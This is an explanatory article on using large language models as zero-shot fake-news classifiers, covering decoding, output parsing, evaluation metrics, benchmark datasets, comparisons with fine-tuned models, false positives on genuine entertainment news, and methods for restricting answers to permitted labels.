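# Zero-shot prompting of large language models as fake-news classifiers: output constraints, abstentions and reliability

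## How does a language model act as a fake-news classifier?

Fake-news detection is the task of deciding whether a news article, a social-media post or a public statement is true or false. Computer scientists usually treat it as sorting items under two labels, "real" and "fake". For years this meant collecting thousands of items that fact-checkers had already judged and training a program on them. With a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues, a user can skip both steps and instead write an instruction in plain language, paste in the item and read the answer. A zero-shot prompt is an instruction that describes the task and the labels but gives no solved examples.

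*FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) defines fake news as false information that people spread deliberately to deceive. But a classifier that receives only text has no information about motives, and the people who label the data mostly don't know them either. In practice, "fake" means that a fact-checker or a platform's moderators judged the item false, or false enough to get the label.

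In a speech announcing a run for president, Donald Trump said that in the last quarter "our gross domestic product was below zero", and added, "Its never below zero." PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rated the statement "Pants on Fire", its lowest grade. When a researcher gives such a statement to a language model, the process has five stages: the prompt, the calculation of next-token probabilities, decoding, parsing and scoring.

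### From prompt to label

Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, tested six models with a fairly typical prompt. It describes the model as an expert in fake-news detection, provides the statement and the speaker's job title, and then gives the instruction "Respond with ONLY one word: either 'TRUE' or 'FALSE'." The last line forbids explanations. Other researchers ask for digits. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Potential of LLMs in Misinformation Detection*, told their models to reply only with 1 for true news or 0 for fake news. An evaluation's label set is the set of answers it accepts.

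Software then cuts the prompt into tokens. A token is a short chunk of text, often a whole common word and otherwise a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. From the full sequence the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. The higher the logit, the better the token fits as the next piece of text. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

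$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. In an invented example, suppose that after the GDP prompt the token "FALSE" has a logit of 3, "TRUE" has 2, and "The", which would open a full sentence, has 0, and that all other tokens can be ignored. At a temperature of 1, "FALSE" has a probability of about 71% and "TRUE" 26%. At 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. At 2, they are 55% and 33%, while "The" rises to 12%, so a high temperature also makes it more likely that the model departs from the requested format. These figures are the probabilities of the next token, not the probability that Trump's statement is false.

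Decoding is the step that picks a token. The program can draw one at random according to the probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Users generally request greedy decoding by setting the temperature to zero. The formula would divide by zero at that setting, but the top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, so software takes that token. In the example, the output is then "FALSE" every time, even if its lead over "TRUE" is only a thousandth of a point. On real hardware, however, tiny numerical differences can reverse a lead that small. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a stop signal or the output reaches a length limit.

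Studies use similar prompts but different generation settings. Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, set the temperature to zero and allowed up to 64 new tokens, enough for much more than one word. Chalehchaleh's group kept each model's default settings and ran everything five times with different random seeds. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, ran most of their GPT-4 experiments at a temperature of 0.5 and later found that zero seemed to work better. Software can also block every token outside the permitted labels, a technique called constrained decoding.

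A language model outputs a string of characters, which a parser must convert into a label. Mapping "FALSE" to "fake" is simple, but someone must decide in advance how to handle "False.", "This claim is mostly false", or a paragraph on how economists measure output. Numeric labels also differ between projects. In the prompts of Chen's and Pelrine's groups, 1 stands for true, while in the scoring formulas of Chalehchaleh's group, 1 stands for false, so a parser copied between projects with opposite conventions would invert every verdict. Any response that the parser cannot map to the label set is an off-label output. For instance, GPT-4 sometimes answered 0.5 when Pelrine and colleagues had told it to give 0 or 1. An evaluator can drop such items, which lowers coverage (the share of items with a verdict), or keep them and decide how to count them, and the choice changes the score.

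### Scoring the answers

The last stage compares each of the model's labels with the one in the dataset. A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes. In this invented example, a model has labelled 100 items, and "fake" is the positive class, meaning the class to be detected.

| | Model answers "fake" | Model answers "real" |
|---|---|---|
| Item is fake | 30 true positives | 10 false negatives |
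| Item is real | 15 false positives | 45 true negatives |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 75 out of 100, or 75%. Precision is the share of "fake" answers that are right, 30 out of 45, or 67%. Recall is the share of fake items that the model labels fake, 30 out of 40, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of real items that the model labels fake, 15 out of 60, or 25%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either of them is low. Here it is 71%. The same formula gives 78% when "real" is the class of interest. Macro-F1 is the average of those two F1 scores, 74%, and gives both classes equal weight regardless of how many items each has.

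Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, which matters when one class is much larger than the other. On FND23, a set of headlines from fact-checking sites, Chen's group measured 89.05% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 47.10 for Vicuna, a small open model from 2023, with a prompt that asked it to think step by step. A classifier with accuracy $a$ that gets every item of the smaller class wrong has an F1 of zero on that class and $2a/(1+a)$ on the other. At 89.05% accuracy, the average of the two is 47.10, so the published scores match those of a model that misses the smaller class completely.

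Precision has a different weakness, because it depends on how common fake items are. If the model in the table, with its 75% recall and 25% false-positive rate, classified 10,000 items from a news feed in which 1 item in 100 is fake, it would flag 75 fake items and 2,475 real ones. Its precision would fall from 67% to 3%, even though the model had not changed. False positives also mislead readers. Chalehchaleh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people believed true news less after a language model had wrongly marked it false.

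### The datasets, and how six grades become two

Research in this field often uses three collections. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a set of short political statements from debates, advertisements, interviews and social media, mostly from 2007 to 2016. The GDP line comes from this set. FakeNewsNet, from Shu's group, contains full articles in two parts: political news checked by PolitiFact and celebrity news checked by the site GossipCop. *MDFEND* (Nan, Cao and colleagues, 2021) introduced Weibo21, a set of Chinese posts from Sina Weibo between December 2014 and March 2021. Weibo21 is still in use, for example in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection* (2026).

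| Dataset | Items | Share fake | Source of the "fake" items | Source of the "real" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR, two labels | 12,836 | 44% | PolitiFact's three lowest grades | PolitiFact's three highest grades |
| FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact part | 1,056 | 41% | PolitiFact rulings | PolitiFact rulings |
| FakeNewsNet, GossipCop part | 22,140 | 24% | GossipCop scores below 5 out of 10 | All articles from E! Online |
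| Weibo21 | 9,128 | 49% | Rulings by Weibo's moderation centre | Posts that the NewsVerify service had verified |

The GossipCop part is somewhat suspect. GossipCop rated about 90% of its stories below 5, so Shu and colleagues had too few true ones and filled the "real" class with articles from a single entertainment site, E! Online. A program could therefore do well by recognising that site's house style. The fake articles are also somewhat uncertain, because GossipCop often gave no link to the story it was debunking and the team had to find it by searching for names and quoted phrases. Articles also disappear from the web, and when Dell'Oglio's group tried to download them in late 2023, they could get only the PolitiFact part.

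Weibo21 is split almost evenly between fake and real posts overall, but not within its nine subject areas. Nan and colleagues report that 76% of the posts about disasters are fake, compared with only 27% of those about finance, so a post's topic alone partly predicts its label.

LIAR's six labels must be reduced to two for binary classification. The labels are the grades PolitiFact's editors give to statements: pants on fire, false, barely true (later renamed "mostly false"), half true, mostly true and true. According to Pelrine's group, the most typical choice in the literature, though not the only one, is to count the lowest three grades as "fake" and the highest three as "real". Dell'Oglio's group used the same split, as did *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019).

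A half-true statement therefore usually counts as real, and a model that calls it false is marked wrong. Pelrine and colleagues count 2,627 half-true statements, about a fifth of the dataset. Labelling them fake instead would change LIAR from 56% real to 65% fake. Some of the apparent error on LIAR arises because the dataset and the model draw the line between real and fake in different places. When Pelrine's group asked GPT-4 to rate truthfulness from 0 to 100, the cut-off that best reproduced LIAR's two labels was 71, not 50, and using it raised accuracy from 64.9% to 68.2%.

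Some items in LIAR can't be judged true or false. Fragments such as "On banning earmarks" make no claim. They may have got into the data because Wang merged three further PolitiFact labels, "full flop", "half flip" and "no flip", into false, half true and true. PolitiFact uses those labels to grade whether politicians have changed their position, not whether they are right. Datasets also differ in how they label satire. LIAR includes a story from a self-described parody site that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire after Facebook users shared it as news, whereas two of the ten datasets in the comparison by Dell’Oglio and colleagues count satire as real.

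### What the model has to go on

*Large Language Model Agent for Fake News Detection* (2024) distinguishes four ways to spot fake news: checking the content against known facts, examining the writing style, assessing the publisher's credibility, and tracing how the item spreads. If the prompt contains only the text, the model cannot trace its spread and usually cannot assess the publisher. It has to rely on facts learned in training, the plausibility of the claims, and the writing style.

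All three could lead the model to answer "FALSE" for the GDP statement. It may have learned the history of American recessions. It may also have learned PolitiFact's article about this statement, in which case it is repeating a verdict, and Dell'Oglio's group concede that they cannot rule out this kind of exposure in their own tests. Without any such memory, the model could still find the statement implausible, since claims containing "never" are easy to disprove. It could also respond to style, since Nan's group observe that fake news often uses opinionated and inflammatory language, and the statement has a little of both.

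Style is the least trustworthy of the three, because fabricated news can be written like a news agency report. Dell'Oglio's group trained DeBERTa, a smaller model, on labelled news and found that it accepted fabricated reports from the Syrian war that named real towns, quoted official-sounding sources and kept a neutral tone. DeBERTa had learned from those datasets, so the finding doesn't transfer directly to zero-shot prompting, but there is still a risk that a prompted model will rely on style. *FactGuard* (2025) tries to reduce this risk by having a language model extract an item's topic and content and write a separate commonsense rationale. A smaller trained model then weighs this output together with the original text.

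A one-word answer doesn't show which of these routes produced it, or whether the reasoning was sound. Taken literally, the first half of the GDP statement is wrong, because a country's output cannot be less than zero, and the second half is right. PolitiFact read the statement as a claim about growth and objected to the second half, because growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years. A model would give the same one-word answer and get the same credit whether it relied on the literal reading or the growth figures.

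PolitiFact's editor reached the verdict by looking up figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the National Bureau of Economic Research, and published the reasoning with links to the sources. Wang notes that such rulings take extensive training in journalism, mainly in finding evidence. A language model without retrieval, called closed-book, cannot look anything up. It cannot determine what "last quarter" referred to if the prompt gives no date, and it has no information about events after its training data ends. Old news is also a problem because the truth of a claim can change after it is labelled, as Chen and colleagues found for some items. A closed-book verdict predicts the label a fact-checker would assign, sometimes accurately, but without checking the claim.

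Experiments by Pelrine's group show how much the missing evidence can matter. They collected LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 PolitiFact statements, nearly all from after the main cut-off of GPT-4's training data. Their annotators found 449 of these impossible to assess because the statement left out essential context or made no claim. From the text alone, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 reached a macro-F1 of 60.5 when it gave scores from 0 to 100, and 68.8 when it answered 0 or 1. Given PolitiFact's own article with the final verdict removed, the same version reached 78.7, and the June version 90.6. This test was easier than checking a new claim, for which no such article exists yet. The title of a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, suggests that the problem remains, and its subtitle extends the point to models that can reason and search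 the web.

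## How accurate are zero-shot verdicts when the model must choose a label?

On ten standard English datasets, a mid-sized open model from 2025 reaches a median F1 of 0.77 when it must answer "real" or "fake", with scores from 0.48 to 0.94 across datasets. A much smaller model usually does better when trained on labelled items from the same dataset, and usually worse when trained on items from elsewhere. Some newer models also label a good deal of genuine news as fake. The averages understate this problem because most news is real.

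All of these verdicts are forced labels, meaning that the prompt or the decoder allows the model to answer only with a label from a fixed set. The model must label even a doubtful case "real" or "fake".

### Prompting against training

In one of the first systematic comparisons, cited by Dell'Oglio and colleagues, Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, could often identify fake news and give reasons from several angles. But it was less accurate than BERT, a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples of the task.

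The 2026 comparison by Dell'Oglio's group is far broader, with 12 methods and 10 public datasets. The methods range from logistic regression on word frequencies, through fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, to three open language models that the group only prompted: Llama3-8B, Zephyr-7B-beta and Qwen3-32B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The group set the temperature to zero and switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode so that the model produced only a final answer. In the prompt, the group described real news as accurate, verifiable and objective, and fake news as false, misleading or lacking credible sources, then asked for a label. The zero-shot scores depended on some labelled data, because the group tried three prompts on labelled validation items and kept the one that did best on the most datasets.

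Two of the group's experiments matter most here. In one, DeBERTa trained on part of a dataset and then classified other items from it. In the other, DeBERTa trained on nine datasets and classified the tenth, which is closer to what happens when a detector meets a new topic. Qwen3 received no training in either. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | DeBERTa, familiar dataset | Qwen3-32B, same test | DeBERTa, unfamiliar dataset | Qwen3-32B, same test |
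|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cidii (Islamic issues) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| NDF (Notre-Dame fire) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Infodemic (Covid-19 posts) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Celebrity (gossip) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Politifact (political articles) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Isot (mixed news) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Horne (politics and satire) | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
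| LIAR-PLUS (short statements) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| FakeVsSatire (politics and satire) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Fakes (war in Syria) | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Median | 0.865 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

DeBERTa beat Qwen3 on nine of the ten familiar datasets, by an average of 0.10. On unfamiliar datasets, DeBERTa's median fell to 0.60, while Qwen3's stayed at 0.77 and Qwen3 won on seven. When DeBERTa was trained on only one other dataset, its median was lower still, at 0.535. Even MERMAID, which was designed for unfamiliar kinds of news, reached only 0.645. Fine-tuning is therefore the better choice when there are plenty of labelled examples of exactly the kind of item to be classified. Without them, a zero-shot prompt is likely to do better, provided that the model is good enough. Llama3-8B was nearly as steady as Qwen3, with medians of 0.74 on familiar datasets and 0.73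 on unfamiliar ones, but Zephyr's median on unfamiliar datasets was 0.615, barely above DeBERTa's.

Ten datasets are not many, though. On the familiar ones, the group's significance test could not separate DeBERTa from Qwen3 at all.

The spread between datasets matters at least as much as the medians. On LIAR-PLUS, a version of LIAR, every method scored between 0.56 and 0.65 even on familiar data, which suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from short statements and disputed grades, not from zero-shot prompting. On the Syrian war reports, no method scored above 0.58 in either experiment, which is close to guessing because that dataset is split almost evenly. The text of a report about an air strike may not reveal whether the report is true.

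Every "real" item in FakeVsSatire is satire, but the prompt tells Qwen3 that real news is factually accurate. A model that followed this instruction would call the satire fake and be marked wrong each time. DeBERTa could learn the dataset's convention from its training examples. Some of its advantage there, and probably on Horne, comes from having learned how the labels are used rather than from being better at spotting falsehoods.

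Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, also found that fine-tuning works better, by a much wider margin. They used ten datasets in five languages, but only three contain fake news: English headlines from FakeNewsNet, the Spanish Fake News Corpus and the Brazilian collection Fake.br. The rest cover hyperpartisan news, harmful tweets and political leaning. They prompted three small open models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at temperature zero. The prompt ruled out abstaining by telling the model, if unsure, to "make the most informed decision you can".

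| Fake-news dataset | Best fine-tuned F1 | Best zero-shot F1, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsNet headlines (English) | 0.945 | 0.551 |
| Spanish Fake News Corpus | 0.863 | 0.469 |
| Fake.br (Portuguese) | 0.976 | 0.304 |

These zero-shot scores are too low to be a reliable measure of the models' accuracy. The three models were right between 14.5% and 33.5% of the time on the Spanish and Brazilian test sets, which are half fake and half real. Maggini and colleagues attribute the poor results to small models' inability to use their world knowledge properly, but a model with no relevant knowledge should still be right about half the time by guessing. Something probably turned correct answers into wrong ones. The parser may have missed many answers, which the team counted as errors, or swapped the two labels. The team reports only a few unparseable outputs, so it is hard to tell what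 happened.

The same models did much better on other tasks. On hyperpartisan articles, Qwen2.5-7B reached an F1 of 0.81 with a detailed rulebook in its prompt, against 0.865 for the best fine-tuned model. Maggini and colleagues' general finding therefore agrees with DeBERTa's lead on familiar datasets, but the size of their gap on fake news is weak evidence of what zero-shot prompting can do. They also trained and tested each model within the same dataset, so their results don't show how well the fine-tuned models would classify unfamiliar news.

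### Genuine news that models call fake

A single F1 score doesn't show which way a model errs. *Too Good to Be True?* (Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 184 English news items, half of them fake and half true reports from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC. The prompt told the models to ignore any prior knowledge of the events and judge only the text's coherence, arguments, sources, style and use of sensational language. The models correctly labelled between 94.6% and 100% of the fake items, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly labelled only 57.6% of the true ones, and GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 fewer than 40%. Only Llama 3.1-70B did well on both halves, with an accuracy of 92.9%.

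The prompt may be partly responsible, because it ruled out the most useful evidence and told each model to mark the false passages, which could encourage the model to find some. No one can be sure, either, that a model has ignored what it learned in training. Gambarra and colleagues compared several wordings of the instruction by reading the models' explanations for six items, but an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

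Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, used newer models and a neutral prompt to measure false positives on genuine entertainment and hard news. The articles came from the GossipCop part of FakeNewsNet, and DeepSeek-V3.2 first sorted them by genre. Two people checked a sample of 400, and their agreed labels matched the model's 93% of the time. This left 1,421 real entertainment articles, such as a report that the television presenter Brooke Burke had filed for divorce, and 379 real hard-news articles, such as one on the toxicology report after the musician Prince's death.

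Lai then gave the text of each article to four models that were current in March 2026, at temperature zero and without retrieved evidence. The prompt required each model to label the article real or fake, score its credibility from 0 to 1 and give a one-sentence rationale. Since all the articles were real, any "fake" label was a false positive.

| Model | False positives, entertainment | False positives, hard news | Gap in percentage points |
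|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The gaps for DeepSeek-V3.2 (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 13.4 points) and GPT-5.2 (4.9 to 12.7) are too large to be sampling noise. The house style of E! Online, the only source of GossipCop's real articles, can't easily explain them either, since Lai found that rewriting entertainment articles in a hard-news style had little consistent effect. GPT-5.2 would be a poor filter even without the gap, because it called about one in eight real hard-news articles fake.

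The two models often produced false positives on different articles. On entertainment news, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 249 false positives and GPT-5.2 produced 297, but only 135 were common to both. These figures come from a single run, and more than a third of DeepSeek-V3.2's false positives changed label on a rerun.

To find out why the models made these mistakes, Lai read the rationales for 85 of them. In 34%, the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. In 25%, it treated entertainment journalism itself as unreliable, and in 7% it did both. The remaining 34% fitted neither pattern. One person coded a convenience sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, the largest identifiable group fits what a forced label would produce. With only two labels available, some models call a story fake because they can't verify it, even though a lack of evidence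 about, say, a celebrity's divorce does not make the story false.

The false-positive rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash look much better, but they don't measure how many fake articles the models catch. A program that answered "real" every time would have a false-positive rate of zero and catch nothing. Lai measured recall only for DeepSeek-V3.2, which caught 51.3% of 347 fake entertainment articles, so it is unknown whether Claude and Gemini catch more.

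### When most of the news is real

DeepSeek-V3.2's two error rates are enough to work out how far a reader could trust its "fake" labels. If $\pi$ is the share of items that are fake, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a site runs 10,000 entertainment articles through the model and 5% of them, or 500, are fake. At 51.3% recall, the model catches about 257 of the fakes and misses 243. At a false-positive rate of 17.5%, it also flags about 1,663 of the 9,500 real articles. Only 257 of its 1,920 flags are therefore correct, a precision of about 13%. Its overall accuracy would be 81%, whereas labelling every article real would be 95% accurate but catch no fakes.

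The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With equal numbers of real and fake articles, as in many test sets, the same model's precision would be 75%. At 24%, the share of fakes in GossipCop, it would be 48%.

Both error rates come from entertainment articles, so the example doesn't carry over directly to political or medical news. If the false-positive rate were 7.4%, as it was on hard news, and recall stayed the same, precision would be about 27% when 5% of articles are fake. With Claude Opus 4.6's false-positive rate of 1.5%, precision would be 64%, but only if Claude also caught half of the fakes, which nobody has shown here. When few articles are fake, the false-positive rate matters more than almost anything else about the classifier.

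### Shortcuts and old test items

Some benchmark scores reflect clues that have little to do with truth, most clearly on Isot. In tests by Dell'Oglio's group, logistic regression, which only weighs how often words occur, scored 0.99 on Isot, and DeBERTa scored 1.00. But after training on Isot, DeBERTa averaged only 0.46 to 0.47 on the other datasets, so it had evidently learned to recognise Isot's two classes without learning much about fake news in general. Qwen3 scored 0.75 on Isot, well below both models, but it had no labelled examples from which to learn these clues.

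Zero-shot prompting doesn't remove this problem entirely. A model can learn in training how an established news agency writes, or that people consider it reliable, and then use the publisher as a proxy for truth. In the dataset that Gambarra and colleagues built, the true items came from reputable outlets and the fake ones from stories that fact-checking sites had debunked. Llama 3.1-70B classified 92.9% of the items correctly, but it could have got many of them right by recognising professional news copy. The rulebook prompt that Maggini and colleagues used for fake news even encourages this shortcut by listing established media and government sources as signs of real news. The shortcut may work on average, but it fails when a reputable outlet makes a mistake or a fabricator copies its style.

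The age of the test items is a harder problem. The ten datasets in the comparison by Dell'Oglio's group cover 2007 to 2021, and Qwen3 appeared in 2025. Its training text could have included the datasets themselves, the fact-checkers' articles behind the labels, or years of later reporting on the same events. Using later reporting is legitimate, but the model won't have that hindsight about this morning's news. The same problem affects the genuine celebrity stories in Lai's test, which were at least seven years old. Claude and Gemini may have had false-positive rates near 1% because they classify such articles well, or because their training data included how the stories turned out.

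Dell'Oglio and colleagues think the effect of exposure is probably limited, because scores dropped when they added solved examples from other datasets to the prompt. This is a weak argument, since irrelevant examples could distract a model whether or not it had seen the test item before, and Qwen3's median fell only from 0.77 to 0.76. Their proposals to test only on items published after a model's training data ends, and to search for test items that closely resemble known training text, are more convincing.

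Pelrine's group had already tried the first of these in 2023 with LIAR-New. GPT-4 did roughly as well on those newer statements as on the old LIAR ones, although the measures and the mix of statements differ. If GPT-4 had memorised PolitiFact's verdicts on LIAR, it should have scored far above 68% on that dataset. Wholesale memorisation is unlikely for Qwen3 on LIAR-PLUS for the same reason, since it scored only 0.60. Memorisation can't be ruled out this way for Cidii or the Notre-Dame fire, where Qwen3's scores of 0.94 and 0.86 could reflect skill, exposure or both.

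## How can the output be restricted to the allowed labels?

Researchers can restrict a model's output to "real" or "fake" in four ways. They can ask for the label in the prompt and search the answer for it, ask again if the label is missing, compare the probabilities of the two labels, or block all tokens that aren't part of a label. A strict constraint guarantees a valid label, but it also removes the evidence that the model would have abstained.

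An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that a model has received an article and an instruction to answer "real" or "fake", and computes these probabilities for the first token of its answer:

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "I", the start of "I cannot verify this" | 0.60 |
| "fake" | 0.18 |
| "real" | 0.12 |
| All other tokens | 0.10 |

Free greedy decoding takes "I", and the model goes on to write that it cannot verify the article. It has abstained.

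### Asking for the label and searching the answer

The simplest method needs only a parser and an instruction such as "answer with one word", and it works with any model. An exact-match parser accepts an answer only if the whole of it is "real" or "fake", usually after converting it to lowercase and removing spaces and full stops. Every accepted label is therefore the model's entire answer, but the model may not give a label at all. In the example, the parser finds no label and records an off-label output. The raw text, if kept, still shows that the model abstained.

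Instructions alone often fail to prevent extra text. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (Vajjala and Shimangaud, 2025) tested GPT-4 and three small open models on classifying short texts by sentiment and topic. The models kept explaining their choices even when the prompt told them not to. Even with Instructor, a software library for structured output, some of the open models added explanations to up to 10% of their answers, which the paper counted as errors.

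An exact match can also reject a right answer because of its formatting. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave models school maths problems and asked for the answers in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange named fields. GPT-4o wrapped every answer in the marks that display text as computer code, so it scored 0% with a strict parser, although 95.7% of its answers were right when read with a more tolerant one. Likewise, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 0% with the strict parser and 88.4% with the tolerant one. An automated search for a better prompt later raised GPT-4o's score with the strict parser to 95.2%.

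Substring matching is more tolerant, because it looks for the label anywhere in the answer. It correctly labels "This article is fake" as "fake", but it gives "This is not fake" the same label and finds "real" inside "It is really hard to say". "I cannot tell whether this is real or fake" contains both labels, so the verdict depends on which one the program looks for first. Matching whole words fixes only the "really" error. These errors are worse than rejected answers, because the parser records an abstention or an opposite verdict as a valid label and the results don't show the mistake.

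*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of parsing chat models' written answers to multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys, using hand labels as the reference. String matching identified the chosen option in 55% of the answers. A small language model identified it in 35% when prompted to read the answers, 96% after fine-tuning on 80 labelled answers, and 99% after fine-tuning on 1,000. String matching should do better on fake news, because one-word verdicts vary less than survey answers, but confirming this requires checking a sample of the parser's decisions by hand.

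### Asking again

When the parser finds no label, the program can send the request again. OpenAI recommends checking the output of its older JSON mode and possibly retrying, because that mode guarantees valid JSON but not any particular fields. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt should produce the same answer, so a retry is useful only with a temperature above zero or a different prompt.

If the program draws tokens at random from the probabilities in the example and retries until it gets a label, each attempt has a 30% chance of success, so it needs 3.3 attempts on average. Three attempts are enough 66% of the time and ten are enough 97% of the time, but no number of attempts guarantees a label. When the program does get one, the chance that it is "fake" is 0.18 / 0.30, or 60%. Retrying therefore means that a model that usually abstains on this article nearly always ends up giving a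 verdict.

The number of failed attempts is good evidence of how readily the model abstains, but it is lost if the program saves only the final label. If the second request also changes the prompt, for example by adding "you must choose one", the program classifies the awkward items with a different prompt from the easy ones, and the final score doesn't measure how well either prompt works on its own.

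### Comparing the probabilities of the labels

An evaluator can also compare the model's probabilities for "fake" and "real" and choose the more probable label, regardless of what the model would write. In the example, "fake" has a probability of 0.18 and "real" 0.12, so the label is "fake". This always gives a label unless the two are tied, but it requires access to the model's probabilities or logits, which vendors don't always provide.

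Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TELLER*, built a fake-news detector around such comparisons. They put several yes-or-no questions about each item to a language model, for example whether a statement in it is true, and a small trained network combined the answers into a verdict. From the logits $v$ of the tokens "Yes" and "No", they computed a truth value for each question:

$$\mu = 2\,\frac{e^{v_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{v_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{v_{\text{No}}}}-1$$

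The value runs from −1 for a firm no to 1 for a firm yes. GPT-3.5's logits were not available, so Liu and colleagues sampled several answers from it and used the counts of "Yes" and "No" instead.

Both versions leave out every response except "Yes" and "No". Liu's group chose this because a model that tends to produce irrelevant tokens might otherwise give "Yes" or "No" a near-zero probability. They treat a value of 0 as "unknown", but 0 means only that the two answers are equally likely. A model that gives "Yes" and "No" 45% each scores 0, as does one that gives them 0.1% each and would almost certainly have written something else.

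*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) defines "probability mass on answer choices" as the sum of the probabilities of all the permitted answers. The comparison of labels leaves this sum out. It is 0.30 in the example, and an evaluator who can compare the labels can always report it too.

Language models usually represent "fake", "Fake" and "fake" with a space in front as different tokens, which divide the probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and showed how it can reverse an answer. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the correct option was written as "U.S. of A.", a much rarer spelling.

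The same can happen to the article in the example. If "Real" with a capital letter accounts for 0.08 of the 0.10 for other tokens, the two spellings of "real" have a combined probability of 0.20, more than the 0.18 for "fake". Comparing only the lower-case tokens still returns "fake". *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) avoids this by adding up the probabilities of the versions with and without capitals and leading spaces. Synonyms are harder to include because nobody can list every way of calling an article false.

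Wiegreffe's group found a simple test for when the problem can't change the chosen label. If the total probability outside the permitted labels is smaller than the gap between the top two labels, adding it all to the runner-up would not change the winner. The example fails this test, with 0.70 outside the labels and a gap of 0.06. The instruction-tuned models the group tested, which had been trained further to follow instructions, passed on at least 95% of questions when the prompt listed the choices and included two solved examples. That figure may not carry over to zero-shot prompts, which have no solved examples.

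**Labels of more than one token.** The probability of a longer label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the ones before it:

$$P(\ell \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\ell_i \mid x,\ell_1,\dots,\ell_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_k$ are the tokens of the label. Each extra factor can only lower the product, so long labels tend to score lower than short ones. A common remedy is to average the tokens' log probabilities. Comparing only the first tokens is quicker but fails when labels start with the same token, as "mostly true" and "mostly false" do.

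A model may favour one label regardless of what the article contains. Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each label's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt that contains no article. If the model in the example gave "fake" 0.30 and "real" 0.10 after the neutral prompt, the corrected scores would be 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6 for "fake" and 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2 for "real", and the verdict would change from "fake" to "real".

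Dividing each label's probability by its neutral probability raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on film reviews from 63.6% to 71.4%. Contextual calibration, which adjusts the probabilities so that an empty input gives every label the same score, reached 75.8%. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, dividing by the neutral probability lowered a smaller GPT-3 model's accuracy from 58.5% to 53.5%. Wiegreffe and colleagues later found that this correction generally lowers the accuracy of models that benefit from seeing the choices in the prompt. Most fake-news prompts list the choices, so the correction needs testing on labelled items before use.

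*GEN-Z* (Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023) computes the probability of the input text given a description of each label, rather than the probability of each label given the text, and combines the results for several paraphrases of the description. With GPT-J, an open model from 2021, this method achieved a macro-F1 of 91.7 on film reviews, compared with 69.5 for an ordinary comparison of the labels. The paper does not test the method on fake news. The method also does not allow for abstention, because it does not compute the probability of a reply such as "I cannot verify this".

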